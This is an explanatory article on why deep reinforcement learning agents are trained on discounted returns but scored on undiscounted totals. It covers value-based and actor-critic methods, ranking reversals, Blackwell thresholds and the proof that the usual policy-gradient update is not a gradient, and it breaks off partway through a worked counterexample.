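# Discounted training and undiscounted scoring in deep reinforcement learning

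## How deep reinforcement learning agents are trained and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward is the agent's only feedback. The agent is not told which action was right, and the reward may come long after the actions that led to it. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the parts of the agent that learn. It became prominent largely because of the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2013 agent that learned to play many Atari 2600 video games from screen pixels, often at about human level. Researchers now use related methods to train simulated robots and large language models.

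In much of this work, researchers train agents on a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward counts for less the further in the future it lies, but score them on the undiscounted sum. The two sums can favour different behaviour, which raises the question of which one, if either, the training maximizes.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Time runs in discrete steps, numbered from zero. At step t, the agent is in state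 S_t, takes action A_t and receives reward R_t for it, and the environment then moves to its next state. For a simulated robot, the state might contain the positions and speeds of the joints, the action might be the torques on them, and the reward might be the distance covered since the last step.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In a small problem, a table can store these probabilities with separate parameters for each state, so changing the policy in one state doesn't affect the others. A neural network uses the same parameters θ for every state, so adjusting θ to improve behaviour in one state generally changes it in others. The network may also be unable to represent some policies. Using a network in this way is called function approximation, and much of reinforcement learning theory holds only for tabular policies.

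Tasks are either episodic or continuing. An episodic task is divided into episodes, each of which begins in a starting state and ends when the agent enters a terminal state, after which it earns no more reward in that episode. A continuing task never ends, so a natural measure of performance is the average reward per step over the long run. Atari games and most robot simulations are episodic, if only because the experimenter stops them after a fixed time.

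The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward. The discounted return gives the reward at the current step full weight, the next one a weight of γ, the one after that γ², and so on. Three further quantities rest on it:

- The state value V_γ(s) is the expected discounted return from state s when the agent follows its policy.
- The action value Q_γ(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows its policy from then on.
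- The advantage is the difference, Q_γ(s, a) − V_γ(s). It is positive when an action is better than what the policy does on average in that state, and negative when it is worse.

In all three, discounting starts from the state being described, so a reward ten steps away has weight γ¹⁰ whether the agent is at the beginning of the episode or at step 900.

An objective, by contrast, scores the whole policy with one number, counted from the start of the episode. The discounted objective is

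J_γ = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …]

and the undiscounted objective is

J_1 = E[R_0 + R_1 + R_2 + …],

where E stands for the expected value over the randomness in the policy and the environment. J_γ is the more convenient of the two to reason about. If no single reward exceeds some maximum R_max, then J_γ cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ), even in a task that never ends, whereas J_1 can grow without limit unless episodes finish. As a statement of what people want from an agent, though, J_γ has few defenders. Nota and Thomas remark that it corresponds to few real-world tasks, and Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, likewise take the undiscounted total to be the quantity of interest in most applications.

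### What discounting does to distant rewards

For many years the usual setting was γ = 0.99. This reduces a reward's weight by 1% for each step of delay, so rewards late in an episode count for much less than they would with γ = 1.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
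| 0.997 | 333 steps | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The effective horizon in the second column is a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still matter. It is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, and the first 100 steps supply 63 of that. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but a reward several horizons away hardly affects a choice made now. With the same γ, a reward of 2 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.73, so a policy that maximizes discounted return takes an immediate reward of 1 instead.

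Standard tasks run much longer than this. Robot simulations built on the MuJoCo physics engine, a common test bed, usually stop at 1,000 steps, which Tang and colleagues point out is ten times the effective horizon of the discount factor most commonly used there. Atari games run longer still. EnvPool, a software library that runs such environments, has a default limit of 27,000 steps, according to its *Atari* documentation. Each step covers four frames of the game, so this is 108,000 frames, or about half an hour of play. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of such an episode has a weight of roughly 10⁻¹¹⁸ at the beginning.

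The half-hour limit is a later convention. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, stopped play after five minutes, and its agents acted on every fifth frame, which allowed at most 3,600 decisions. The limit also affects the score. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), if an agent survives to the limit and gains points at a steady rate, it scores six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. An Atari score therefore estimates J_1 for the game with the experimenter's time limit imposed.

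The scoring involves no discount, so a point won in the last minute of a game counts as much as one won in the first. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to the DQN in one agent and tested it on 57 Atari games. After every million steps of training, they suspended learning, let the latest agent play for 500,000 frames and averaged its game scores. They then rescaled the scores for each game so that 0% matched random play and 100% matched a human expert's average score.

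The difference between discounted training and undiscounted scoring can matter when an agent plays well enough. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which describes a high-scoring Atari agent that trains on a desktop computer, sets γ to 0.997 instead of 0.99. According to the paper, a lower discount factor changes which policy is optimal at high levels of play, so even an agent that maximizes discounted reward fails to get the highest total reward.

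### Value-based agents

The DQN and its descendants learn action values and derive their behaviour from them. The network takes in a state and puts out an estimate of Q_γ for each available action. To train it, the algorithm draws past steps from a large memory and, for each one, builds a target:

target = reward received + γ × (highest estimated action value in the next state).

The DQN then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this target and the network's estimate for the action the agent took. If the episode ended at that step, the target is the reward alone. Otherwise, the target also includes one of the network's own estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping. The DQN computes the target with an older copy of the network, refreshed periodically, so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

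Bootstrapping propagates the value of a reward backwards through the states that lead up to it. Suppose that an action at the end of a long corridor earns the only reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.99, the value of that action converges to 1, the best value one step earlier to 0.99, the one before that to 0.98, and the best value 100 steps back to 0.37. Each target is computed from only the immediate reward and the next state's estimate, but the discount compounds over the 100 steps because each target multiplies that estimate by γ.

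The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. During training, it also tries alternatives by picking a random action a small fraction of the time or by using noise in the network. γ affects training only through the target. The training loss measures prediction errors and includes neither J_γ nor J_1.

### Actor-critic agents and the policy gradient theorem

An actor-critic agent learns a policy, called the actor, and a separate estimate of future return, called the critic. The actor is usually a neural network that outputs action probabilities. After a step, the agent uses the critic to estimate the advantage of the action just taken, for instance as the reward plus γ times the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. The update makes the action more likely in that state if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. The critic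 also learns to predict returns better, often from bootstrapped targets like those of the DQN.

The justification for this procedure is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved both for the average reward and for the discounted return from a starting state. The gradient of J_γ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises J_γ fastest. For the discounted objective the theorem gives it as

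∇J_γ = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ∇log π(A_t | S_t) · Q_γ(S_t, A_t) ].

The middle factor, ∇log π(A_t | S_t), is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The action value scales the step in that direction, and replacing it with the advantage does not change the expected result. Although changing a policy also changes which states the agent reaches, the formula needs no term for that effect, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient by running the current policy and recording what happens.

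Discounting appears twice in this formula. Q_γ discounts each reward by the number of steps between the action and the reward. The factor γ^t in front, called the outer discount factor, scales the whole update by the number of steps since the episode began. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an action at step 500 earns an extra reward of 1 ten steps later. This reward has a weight of 0.90 in Q_γ, and the outer factor at step 500 is 0.007. Their product is about 0.006, which is what the reward adds to J_γ, since it arrives 510 steps after the start of the episode. An exact gradient of J_γ therefore gives almost no weight to what the agent does late in an episode.

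Most implementations leave the outer factor out. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that none of them applied it explicitly in the actor's update. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned this. The omission follows easily from how the programs handle data. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine used by algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. The program runs the current policy, stores the steps in a buffer and draws batches from it uniformly, so a step from late in an episode is as likely to be drawn as an early one, although the theorem for J_γ requires the late step to count for less.

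There is also a case for leaving it out on purpose. Tang and colleagues give the intuitive argument: if the real goal is the total over 1,000 steps, a weight that falls below 1% before the halfway point throws away most of the episode. An experimenter might instead keep the exact formula and raise γ to 0.999 or more, so that the effective horizon covers the whole episode, but they report that this rarely works well in practice. What remains is the uncorrected update,

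E[ Σ_t ∇log π(A_t | S_t) · Q_γ(S_t, A_t) ],

with the discount inside the action value and none in front. It resembles the gradient of J_γ and the gradient of J_1 without being the formula for either, and Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be the gradient of any function.

### Three places for a discount

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) uses separate symbols for the discount in the objective (γ), in the actor's update (γ_A, the outer discount factor) and in the critic (γ_C). In theory all three should be equal, but in practice γ_A is nearly always 1 and γ_C is below 1, while the score corresponds to γ = 1.

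| | Objective, γ | Actor's update, γ_A | Critic, γ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of J_γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Exact gradient of J_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common practice | 1 (in scoring) | 1 | 0.99 |

If the objective is J_1, the actor's update is correct, but the critic discounts future rewards too heavily. If it is J_γ, the critic is correct and the error is the missing outer factor in the actor's update. Value-based agents have no separate actor, so their only mismatch is that the target is discounted and the score is not.

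Published papers differ on whether the objective is discounted. Hessel and colleagues write that an agent aims to maximize its expected discounted return, but they rank their agents by undiscounted game scores. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) define the objective as the undiscounted total reward and treat the discount factor γ as a setting of the algorithm that makes gradient estimates less noisy but adds some bias. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) states the problem the same way. Classically, γ is part of the task because it expresses how much the future is worth. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, observes that deep reinforcement learning has made this distinction less clear, because a lower γ tends to give more stable results even when the objective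 is undiscounted.

A recent line of work on language models avoids this mismatch by training with γ = 1 throughout, as Lee and Ryu (2025) note in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*. All three discounts are then equal, but most of the existing convergence theory no longer applies because it assumes γ below 1.

The literature offers four accounts of what agents optimize when they are trained with a discount and scored without one. The most literal is that the agent maximizes the discounted return, J_γ, and its undiscounted score is a by-product. Nota and Thomas conclude that the usual policy-gradient update follows no objective in the general case. Schulman and colleagues treat the agent as maximizing the undiscounted total, J_1, and accept some bias in return for steadier learning. The most radical account is that maximizing discounted return in a continuing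 task is not a well-defined problem once function approximation is used.

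## The view that the agent maximizes discounted return

Value-based agents such as the DQN fit this view best because they learn only from targets that contain γ. The action values of the policy that is optimal under discounting are the only ones that match all of their own targets. Repeated updates converge to these values because each target multiplies the next state's estimate by γ, which shrinks any error in it. If no estimate is off by more than 10, recomputing all of them at γ = 0.99 leaves no error above 9.9, and after 1,000 rounds none is above 0.0005. An agent that stores a separate estimate for each state and action, and tries every action often enough to average out chance, therefore learns the exact discounted values, and its greedy action maximizes the discounted return.

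This holds in every state at once, so it doesn't matter how training weights early and late steps. The omitted outer discount factor that complicates matters for actor-critic agents has no counterpart here. With γ = 1, the targets no longer shrink errors in this way, and training can diverge, particularly where the agent can return to states it has already visited, as Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*.

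If the view is right, a disappointing score needs no special explanation, because the agent learned to maximize discounted return and was scored on undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas describe the resulting behaviour as short-sightedness and regard it as a well-understood drawback of discounting. The view also implies that an agent that learns well should score well wherever the two objectives rank policies alike. Where the rankings differ, it should follow the discounted one, even though this lowers its score.

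### When the two objectives agree

Discounting does not change how policies rank when the only reward comes at the end of a fixed-length episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) considers agents that earn 1 at step H if they have met a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision, and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted return is γ^H times the probability of success. In a long episode γ^H is tiny, but it is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest discounted return also succeeds most often.

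The objectives also agree when every step earns the same reward and nothing is random. An episode of L steps with reward r has a total of rL and a discounted return of r(1−γ^L)/(1−γ). Both rise with L if r is positive and fall if r is negative. Yin and colleagues prove this and list several standard test tasks with constant rewards. In CartPole, the agent gets +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and in Acrobot it gets −1 for each step until it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. The proof assumes that each policy has a single episode length, so it covers only policies that don't randomize.

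Success rewards become less safe if the episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds. A success at step T is then worth γ^T, so speed counts as well as reliability. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds half the time after 100 steps has a discounted return of 0.18, while one that always succeeds after 200 steps has only 0.13. Adalat and colleagues bound this distortion. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, the discounted return lies between γ^H times the success probability and the success probability itself, and the two differ by at most ξ whenever

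γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

The policy with the highest discounted return then has a success probability within ξ of the best possible. For ξ = 0.05 and H = 1,000, the formula gives a γ of about 0.99995, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 19,500 steps, nearly twenty times the length of the longest episode.

More generally, a high enough γ works in any given finite task. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes the discounted return for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal.

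*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a threshold exists. The discounted value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the curves for two policies either coincide or cross a finite number of times. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a last crossing, after which the same policy stays best. If every policy eventually ends the episode, discounted values approach undiscounted totals as γ approaches 1, so this policy also has the highest undiscounted total.

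The threshold for γ can be very close to 1 even in a tiny task. In a five-state example from a family that Allamigeon and colleagues construct, the agent can wait at the bottom of a ladder for a reward of 0, or attempt to climb it for a reward of −3 per attempt. Each of the four upward moves succeeds with probability 1/10, and a failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. On average, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so the agent accumulates a reward of about −30,000 before reaching the top. Climbing has a higher discounted return than waiting only if the effective horizon exceeds roughly 30,000 steps, which means a γ of about 0.99997. In the worst case, the required horizon grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states.

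The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards and on how small the transition probabilities can be, and an experimenter training an agent on a video game has no practical way to calculate it. Setting the discount factor higher than necessary to be safe can make training much longer, since the guaranteed training time for some model-free methods grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

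### Ranking reversals

Below the threshold, the policy with the higher discounted return may have the lower total. In an example from Nota and Thomas, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. The later reward is worth 2γ², which exceeds 1 only if γ is above 0.707. At γ = 0.5, the discounted returns are 1 and 0.5 but the totals are 1 and 2, so the policy that maximizes discounted return has the lower total. A higher γ fixes this example, but the problem returns if the delay is at least 69 steps at γ = 0.99, or 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

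A moderate increase in γ can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Left has the higher total, 10 against 0. The discounted return of the right branch is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.1 the gain is discounted to 5, at γ = 0.5 the gain is worth 25 and the loss only 12.5, and at γ = 0.9 the two nearly cancel. As γ rises, the ranking is right, then wrong, then right again, so the Blackwell threshold must be the last crossing, not the first. With 100 steps between the gain and the loss, the ranking is still wrong at γ = 0.99, where the right branch is worth about 31.

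Uncertainty about how long an episode will last causes a different kind of reversal. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1, and the agent can choose between an episode of exactly 100 steps and a gamble with equal chances of 10 or 250 steps. The gamble has the higher expected total, 130 against 100. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 63.4 for 100 steps, 9.6 for 10 steps and 91.9 for 250 steps, so the gamble has an expected discounted return of 50.7, which is lower than the 63.4 for the fixed episode.

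This happens because discounted return levels off as an episode gets longer, and even an endless episode has a discounted return of only 100. The extra steps in the lucky case therefore add less than the missing steps in the unlucky case take away. An agent that maximizes discounted return is in this sense risk-averse, although nothing in the score penalizes risk. The reversal persists until γ reaches about 0.996. Since every step gives the same reward, as in CartPole, the example also shows how much the agreement for constant rewards depends on the absence of chance.

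### A loop whose reward depends on γ

Yin and colleagues make the stronger claim that when an agent can return to earlier states, raising γ may fail to align the discounted and undiscounted objectives, however close to 1 it gets. Their example has two ordinary states and a terminal state. In the first state, the agent receives a reward of −1 whether it stays or moves to the second. In the second, it can end the episode with a reward of −1 or return to the first state with a reward of γ.

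Leaving by the shortest route from the first state gives a total of −2. Each lap of the loop gives −1 + γ, a small loss, so circling for ever gives a total of minus infinity. But the reward for returning comes one step after the payment, so the discounted return of circling is

(−1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²) = −1,

while that of leaving is −1 − γ. Circling has the higher discounted return at every γ between 0 and 1, and no policy has a lower total.

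The example works at every γ because the reward for returning rises with γ. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 also raises that reward from 0.9 to 0.99, which changes the task so that each lap loses less reward. If the reward is fixed at c, with c below 1, circling has the higher discounted return only while γ² + γ is less than 1 + c. The reversal ends near γ = 0.966 for c = 0.9 and near γ = 0.997 for c = 0.99.

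Blackwell's result leads one to expect this. Every γ fails on some loop, but Yin and colleagues have not produced a single loop on which every γ fails. Their warning still matters in practice to an experimenter who uses one discount factor across many tasks, or who doesn't know how close a loop's rewards come to offsetting its losses.

They also derive an upper bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by training with a discount. Two of its three terms contain the discounted Bellman loss, which is the average squared difference between the learned action values and their targets. These terms vanish if the agent fits its targets exactly. The last term does not:

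2 · L_max · √C · (1−γ) · M.

L_max is the length of the longest possible episode, and M is a limit on the size of the learned action values. C is at least 1 and grows when the training data cover some behaviour poorly. No amount of training reduces the term, which arises because replacing γ with 1 would change each target by up to (1−γ)M, and the effect can accumulate over the whole episode.

The bound limits the possible damage but does not show that any occurs, and it is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, action values can reach 100, so (1−γ)M equals 1 and the last term is at least 2·L_max. The returns of two policies can never differ by more than that. In a task with an endless loop, L_max and the bound are both infinite, which is compatible with any gap, including none. The inference that a higher γ cannot help therefore rests on the loop example, whose reward changes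 with γ. In tasks with a finite time limit, the last term does fall towards zero once the effective horizon is much longer than the longest episode.

### Changing the rewards instead of the discount factor

Yin and colleagues propose two remedies that leave γ unchanged. The simpler one changes the terminal value, which the target assigns to the state after the episode ends and which is normally 0. In the loop, a terminal value of 2/γ raises the discounted return of leaving from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which is higher than the −1 for circling. The score doesn't include the terminal value, so the ranking by total reward stays the same.

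They tested the idea on a ten-state task with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. Ordinary steps earned between 0.1 and 0.2, and ending the episode earned 20. Under discounting, even an endless run of ordinary steps is worth at most 20, so ending at once is at least as good. Without discounting, 500 ordinary steps are worth 50 to 100. With a terminal value of 0, both a DQN and A2C, an actor-critic method, learned a poor policy. With the terminal value that the theory prescribes, which is below −2,000, both learned to keep the episode going.

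A second task reversed the signs, so that each ordinary step gave a reward between -0.1 and -0.2 and ending the episode gave -20. With a terminal value of 0, the agents ran to the 500-step limit, which was the worst policy. A positive terminal value cut the episodes to about 100 steps. For negative rewards, the theorem guarantees that the agent will avoid the worst policy, but not that it will reach the best one.

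The most direct evidence that agents follow the discounted return comes from experiments in which Yin and colleagues deliberately chose a bad terminal value. In CartPole with γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up forever gives a discounted return of 100. They set the terminal value to 100.1, so dropping the pole immediately became slightly better than never dropping it. They did not change the game or its scoring. A2C had reached the 500-step limit with a terminal value of 0, but with the new value it ended its episodes within ten steps.

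The DQN's performance also fell, though its episodes still lasted more than 100 steps. In Acrobot, a terminal value of −100.1 stopped both agents from reaching the goal within the time limit. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were maximizing the score, since the experimenters had changed only the discounted ranking. The DQN's weaker response shows that a trained network may not find the exact optimum, particularly when ending the episode is only slightly better.

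The other remedy recalibrates the rewards in recorded episodes. The algorithm sorts the episodes by total reward and reassigns their discounted returns in the same order, so that the episode with the highest total also has the highest discounted return. Above a certain score, it imposes a minimum slope, so that a given increase in the total always raises the discounted return noticeably. It then adds the same amount to every reward in an episode to bring its discounted return to the newly assigned value.

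Yin and colleagues switched this on halfway through training in four control tasks: two versions of LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2D. At γ = 0.97 it improved performance in all four, and in LunarLander the agents did about as well as with ordinary training at γ = 0.99. The minimum slope had to be chosen carefully. On the continuous version of LunarLander, the actor-critic method SAC averaged 218 points with a slope of 0.1 but 119 with 0.4, and results at 0.4 varied widely between runs.

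The advantage was clearer in long tasks. With episodes of up to 8,000 steps on Walker2D and Humanoid, a simulated human figure, recalibration at γ = 0.99 beat unmodified training at both 0.99 and 0.999. Raising γ to 0.999 lengthened some episodes but also pushed discounted returns above 1,000. Yin and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the network's difficulty in fitting such large values.

If agents follow discounted returns, correcting the order of those returns should raise the score, and it did. But the experiments don't show that the corrected order caused the improvement, because recalibration also changes the size of the rewards and can give the same action in the same state different rewards in different episodes.

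### Reversals in games and other tasks

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and the penalty for missed gates arrives as one sum at the end, as *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), a thesis that used the game to test a learning algorithm, puts the minimum workable γ at 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. Below that, the penalty has too little effect on decisions early in the run. The agent also gains by taking longer to finish, because a later penalty is discounted more.

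In a task with a penalty of c per step and a further penalty of P at the end, delaying the end always lowers the undiscounted return, but it raises the discounted return whenever P is greater than c/(1−γ). This threshold is 100c at γ = 0.99 and 5,000c at γ = 0.9998.

*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) tested higher discount factors with a variant of DQN whose altered loss function kept training stable. It set γ for each game between 0.99 and 0.9998, according to how often rewards appeared. The agent achieved the best test result then published on Skiing, and large values of γ also helped on Private Eye and Venture. A large γ did not help in every game, since it forces the network to predict distant rewards that are often irrelevant to the task.

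Discounting can also hurt the performance of agents built on language models. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to complete tasks across several software applications, with a reward for success and smaller rewards for verified progress. At γ = 0.95, a success 40 turns away is worth only 0.13. Discounting the return from each turn made the agents' attempts shorter and caused them to fail some of the harder tasks, and undiscounted returns gave better results at all three sizes. With the largest model, an existing method that used γ = 0.95 completed 57% of tasks on one test set, compared with 75% for a standard method with no discount. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the discount factor. These are policy-gradient methods, so agents can prefer early success even when they don't learn action values.

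Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test of the short-sightedness account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. They trained a version of the DQN to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm while it solved a puzzle on strings of n bits. The reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of evaluations spent, so a higher total meant a faster solution. Episodes were longer for longer strings. A good policy from the theoretical literature took about 67 steps at n = 50 and 150 at n = 100, and the second figure is already beyond the effective horizon of γ = 0.99. The table gives the running time of the best policies they found, divided by n, so lower numbers are better.

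| Discount factor | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 7.72 | 8.21 |
| 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| 0.995 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 6.72 | 7.20 |
| 0.9998 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 5.88 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

The pattern is largely what we would expect from a short-sighted agent. Moving from γ = 0.99 to 1 cuts running time by about 9% at n = 50 and 30% at n = 300, where episodes are longest. But when Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a suitable constant from every reward to encourage exploration, γ = 0.99 gave 5.99 at n = 300, better than the 6.28 for γ = 1. The constant also penalizes long episodes, so it changes the objective as well as the exploration. Even so, a discounted agent matched the best undiscounted result in the table without an increase in γ.

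The highest discount factor does not always give the highest total when the agent uses a table instead of a network, either. Samiei and colleagues gave such agents 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards on a grid and tried ten discount factors, including 1. The best totals came from effective horizons of only 16 and 32 steps. An exact learner with γ = 1 would have scored at least as well as these agents, but the γ = 1 agent they tested had limited training, and its table recorded its position and direction but not which rewards remained. The argument from exact learning identifies the policy that a value-based agent's targets favour, but an agent that learns imperfectly may score better with targets that favour a different policy.

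## The view that the usual policy-gradient update follows no objective

The argument that value-based agents maximize discounted return doesn't carry over to actor-critic agents. Most of these follow the uncorrected update, which omits the outer discount factor γ^t and so isn't the gradient of J_γ. Nota and Thomas proved that, in general, it isn't the gradient of any other function of the policy either. If it were, the agent would be maximizing that function, even if its designers had specified a different objective, and the usual guarantees for gradient ascent would apply. With suitable step sizes and a smooth, bounded function, training would approach points where the function has zero slope.

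### The missing factor

The question goes back to Thomas's *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2014). Natural actor-critics measure the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's action probabilities rather than its parameters. Peters and Schaal, who developed two popular methods of this kind, had claimed that their updates matched the natural gradient of J_γ on average. Thomas showed that the updates did not match it, because they lacked the factor γ^t.

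The error came from the way the methods collected data. Like PPO, they gave late steps the same weight as early ones.

Thomas demonstrated the effect in a task where the state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does. The reward is −(a − s)², so the best action a equals the state s. But the policy has only one parameter, θ, which sets its average action in every state. Without discounting, the best θ is about 0.5. Discounting gives the early states more weight, which lowers the best θ to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The methods that included γ^t found the lower values, while three methods without it stayed near 0.5 at every discount factor.

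In this task, the uncorrected methods maximized the undiscounted total. Each action affects only its own reward, so the discount inside the action value does not change which action looks best. The outer factor is the only discount that matters here, and these methods omit it.

Thomas suggested that the uncorrected methods might be maximizing a different objective, and for continuing tasks the natural candidate was the average reward. It can be written as

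average reward = (1−γ) · Σ_s D(s) · V_γ(s),

where D(s) is the fraction of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run. The formula holds for every γ below 1. If the agent starts from a state drawn from D, each future step earns the average reward in expectation, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ).

A change in the policy affects this expression in two ways: it changes the values V_γ, and it changes how often the agent visits each state. Thomas proved that the uncorrected update accounts only for the first effect. The natural-gradient version therefore follows the average reward exactly if the second effect cancels out, that is, if

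Σ_s V_γ(s) · ∇D(s) = 0.

This is true, for example, when the policy has no influence on which states the agent visits. The condition is sufficient, so the two directions may also agree in other cases, but a task where actions don't affect later states has little need for reinforcement learning. The argument also fails for episodic tasks, because every episode eventually reaches the terminal state and stays there, so D is zero for every state before it. This left open whether the update had an objective in Atari games and robot simulations.

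Thomas derived corrected methods but advised using them only when maximizing the discounted return is essential. One option was to cut off each recorded episode at random, with probability 1−γ after every step, and then train with γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, this keeps about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode on average. Weighting each step by γ^t wastes less data but still ignores most of what happens late in an episode.

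### Rewriting the update as a sum over states

Nota and Thomas, who studied the episodic case, wrote in their 2020 abstract that the update followed by most methods "is not the gradient of any function". An October 2026 revision keeps the counterexample but states the claim more precisely. For every γ below 1, there is a finite episodic task and a smooth policy for which the update is not a gradient, even within a small region of parameter values. The theorem applies to the expected update, summed over the steps of an episode, with exact action values and data from the current policy.

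Their proof begins by rewriting the update. If F stands for the uncorrected update, then

F = Σ_s d(s) · ∇V_γ(s),

d(s) = Pr(S_0 = s) + (1−γ) · [Pr(S_1 = s) + Pr(S_2 = s) + …].

The term ∇V_γ(s) is the exact gradient of the discounted return from state s, so it includes an outer discount factor counted from s. The gradient from the starting state therefore gives step t a weight of γ^t, while the uncorrected update gives every step a weight of 1. Adding 1−γ times the gradient from each later state brings each step's total weight to 1. At γ = 0.9, step 2 gets a weight of 0.81 from the starting state, 0.09 from the state at step 1 and 0.10 from the state at step 2, for a total of 1.

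Similarly, the discounted objective J_γ is the sum over states of the starting probability times V_γ(s). Its gradient is the same sum with ∇V_γ(s) in place of V_γ(s), with no extra term because the policy cannot affect where episodes start. F instead uses the weights d(s), which also include later visits and so depend on the policy, but it does not account for how a change in the parameters would change those weights.

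### The symmetry test

The gradient of a function J with two parameters, θ1 and θ2, has two components, the slope of J in the θ1 direction and the slope in the θ2 direction. The rate at which the first slope changes with θ2 must equal the rate at which the second slope changes with θ1. These rates, called cross-derivatives, are equal because each is the second derivative of J with respect to both parameters, taken in a different order. This is the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem, which requires the second derivatives to be continuous. If the cross-derivatives of a smooth update differ at some point, the update cannot be the gradient of any function in the region around that point.

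Applied to F, the product rule gives the rate at which parameter i changes component j:

∂F_j/∂θ_i = Σ_s d(s) · ∂²V_γ(s)/∂θ_i∂θ_j + Σ_s ∂d(s)/∂θ_i · ∂V_γ(s)/∂θ_j.

Swapping i and j leaves the first sum unchanged but can change the second, which combines the effect of one parameter on the agent's visits with the effect of the other on its values. For instance, the symmetry breaks if one parameter affects which states the agent reaches and the other affects only the reward it receives there.

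### A task with two decisions

The counterexample contains one parameter of each kind. The agent starts in state 1, where it can continue to state 2 or end the episode. Neither action earns a reward. In state 2, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and both end the episode.

The policy has a separate parameter for each state. The agent continues from state 1 with probability p = σ(θ1) and takes the rewarding action in state 2 with probability q = σ(θ2). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and its slope σ' is always positive.

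The calculation takes four steps:

1. The value of state 2 is q, the probability of earning the reward there. The value of state 1 is γpq, since the reward comes one step later and only if the agent continues.
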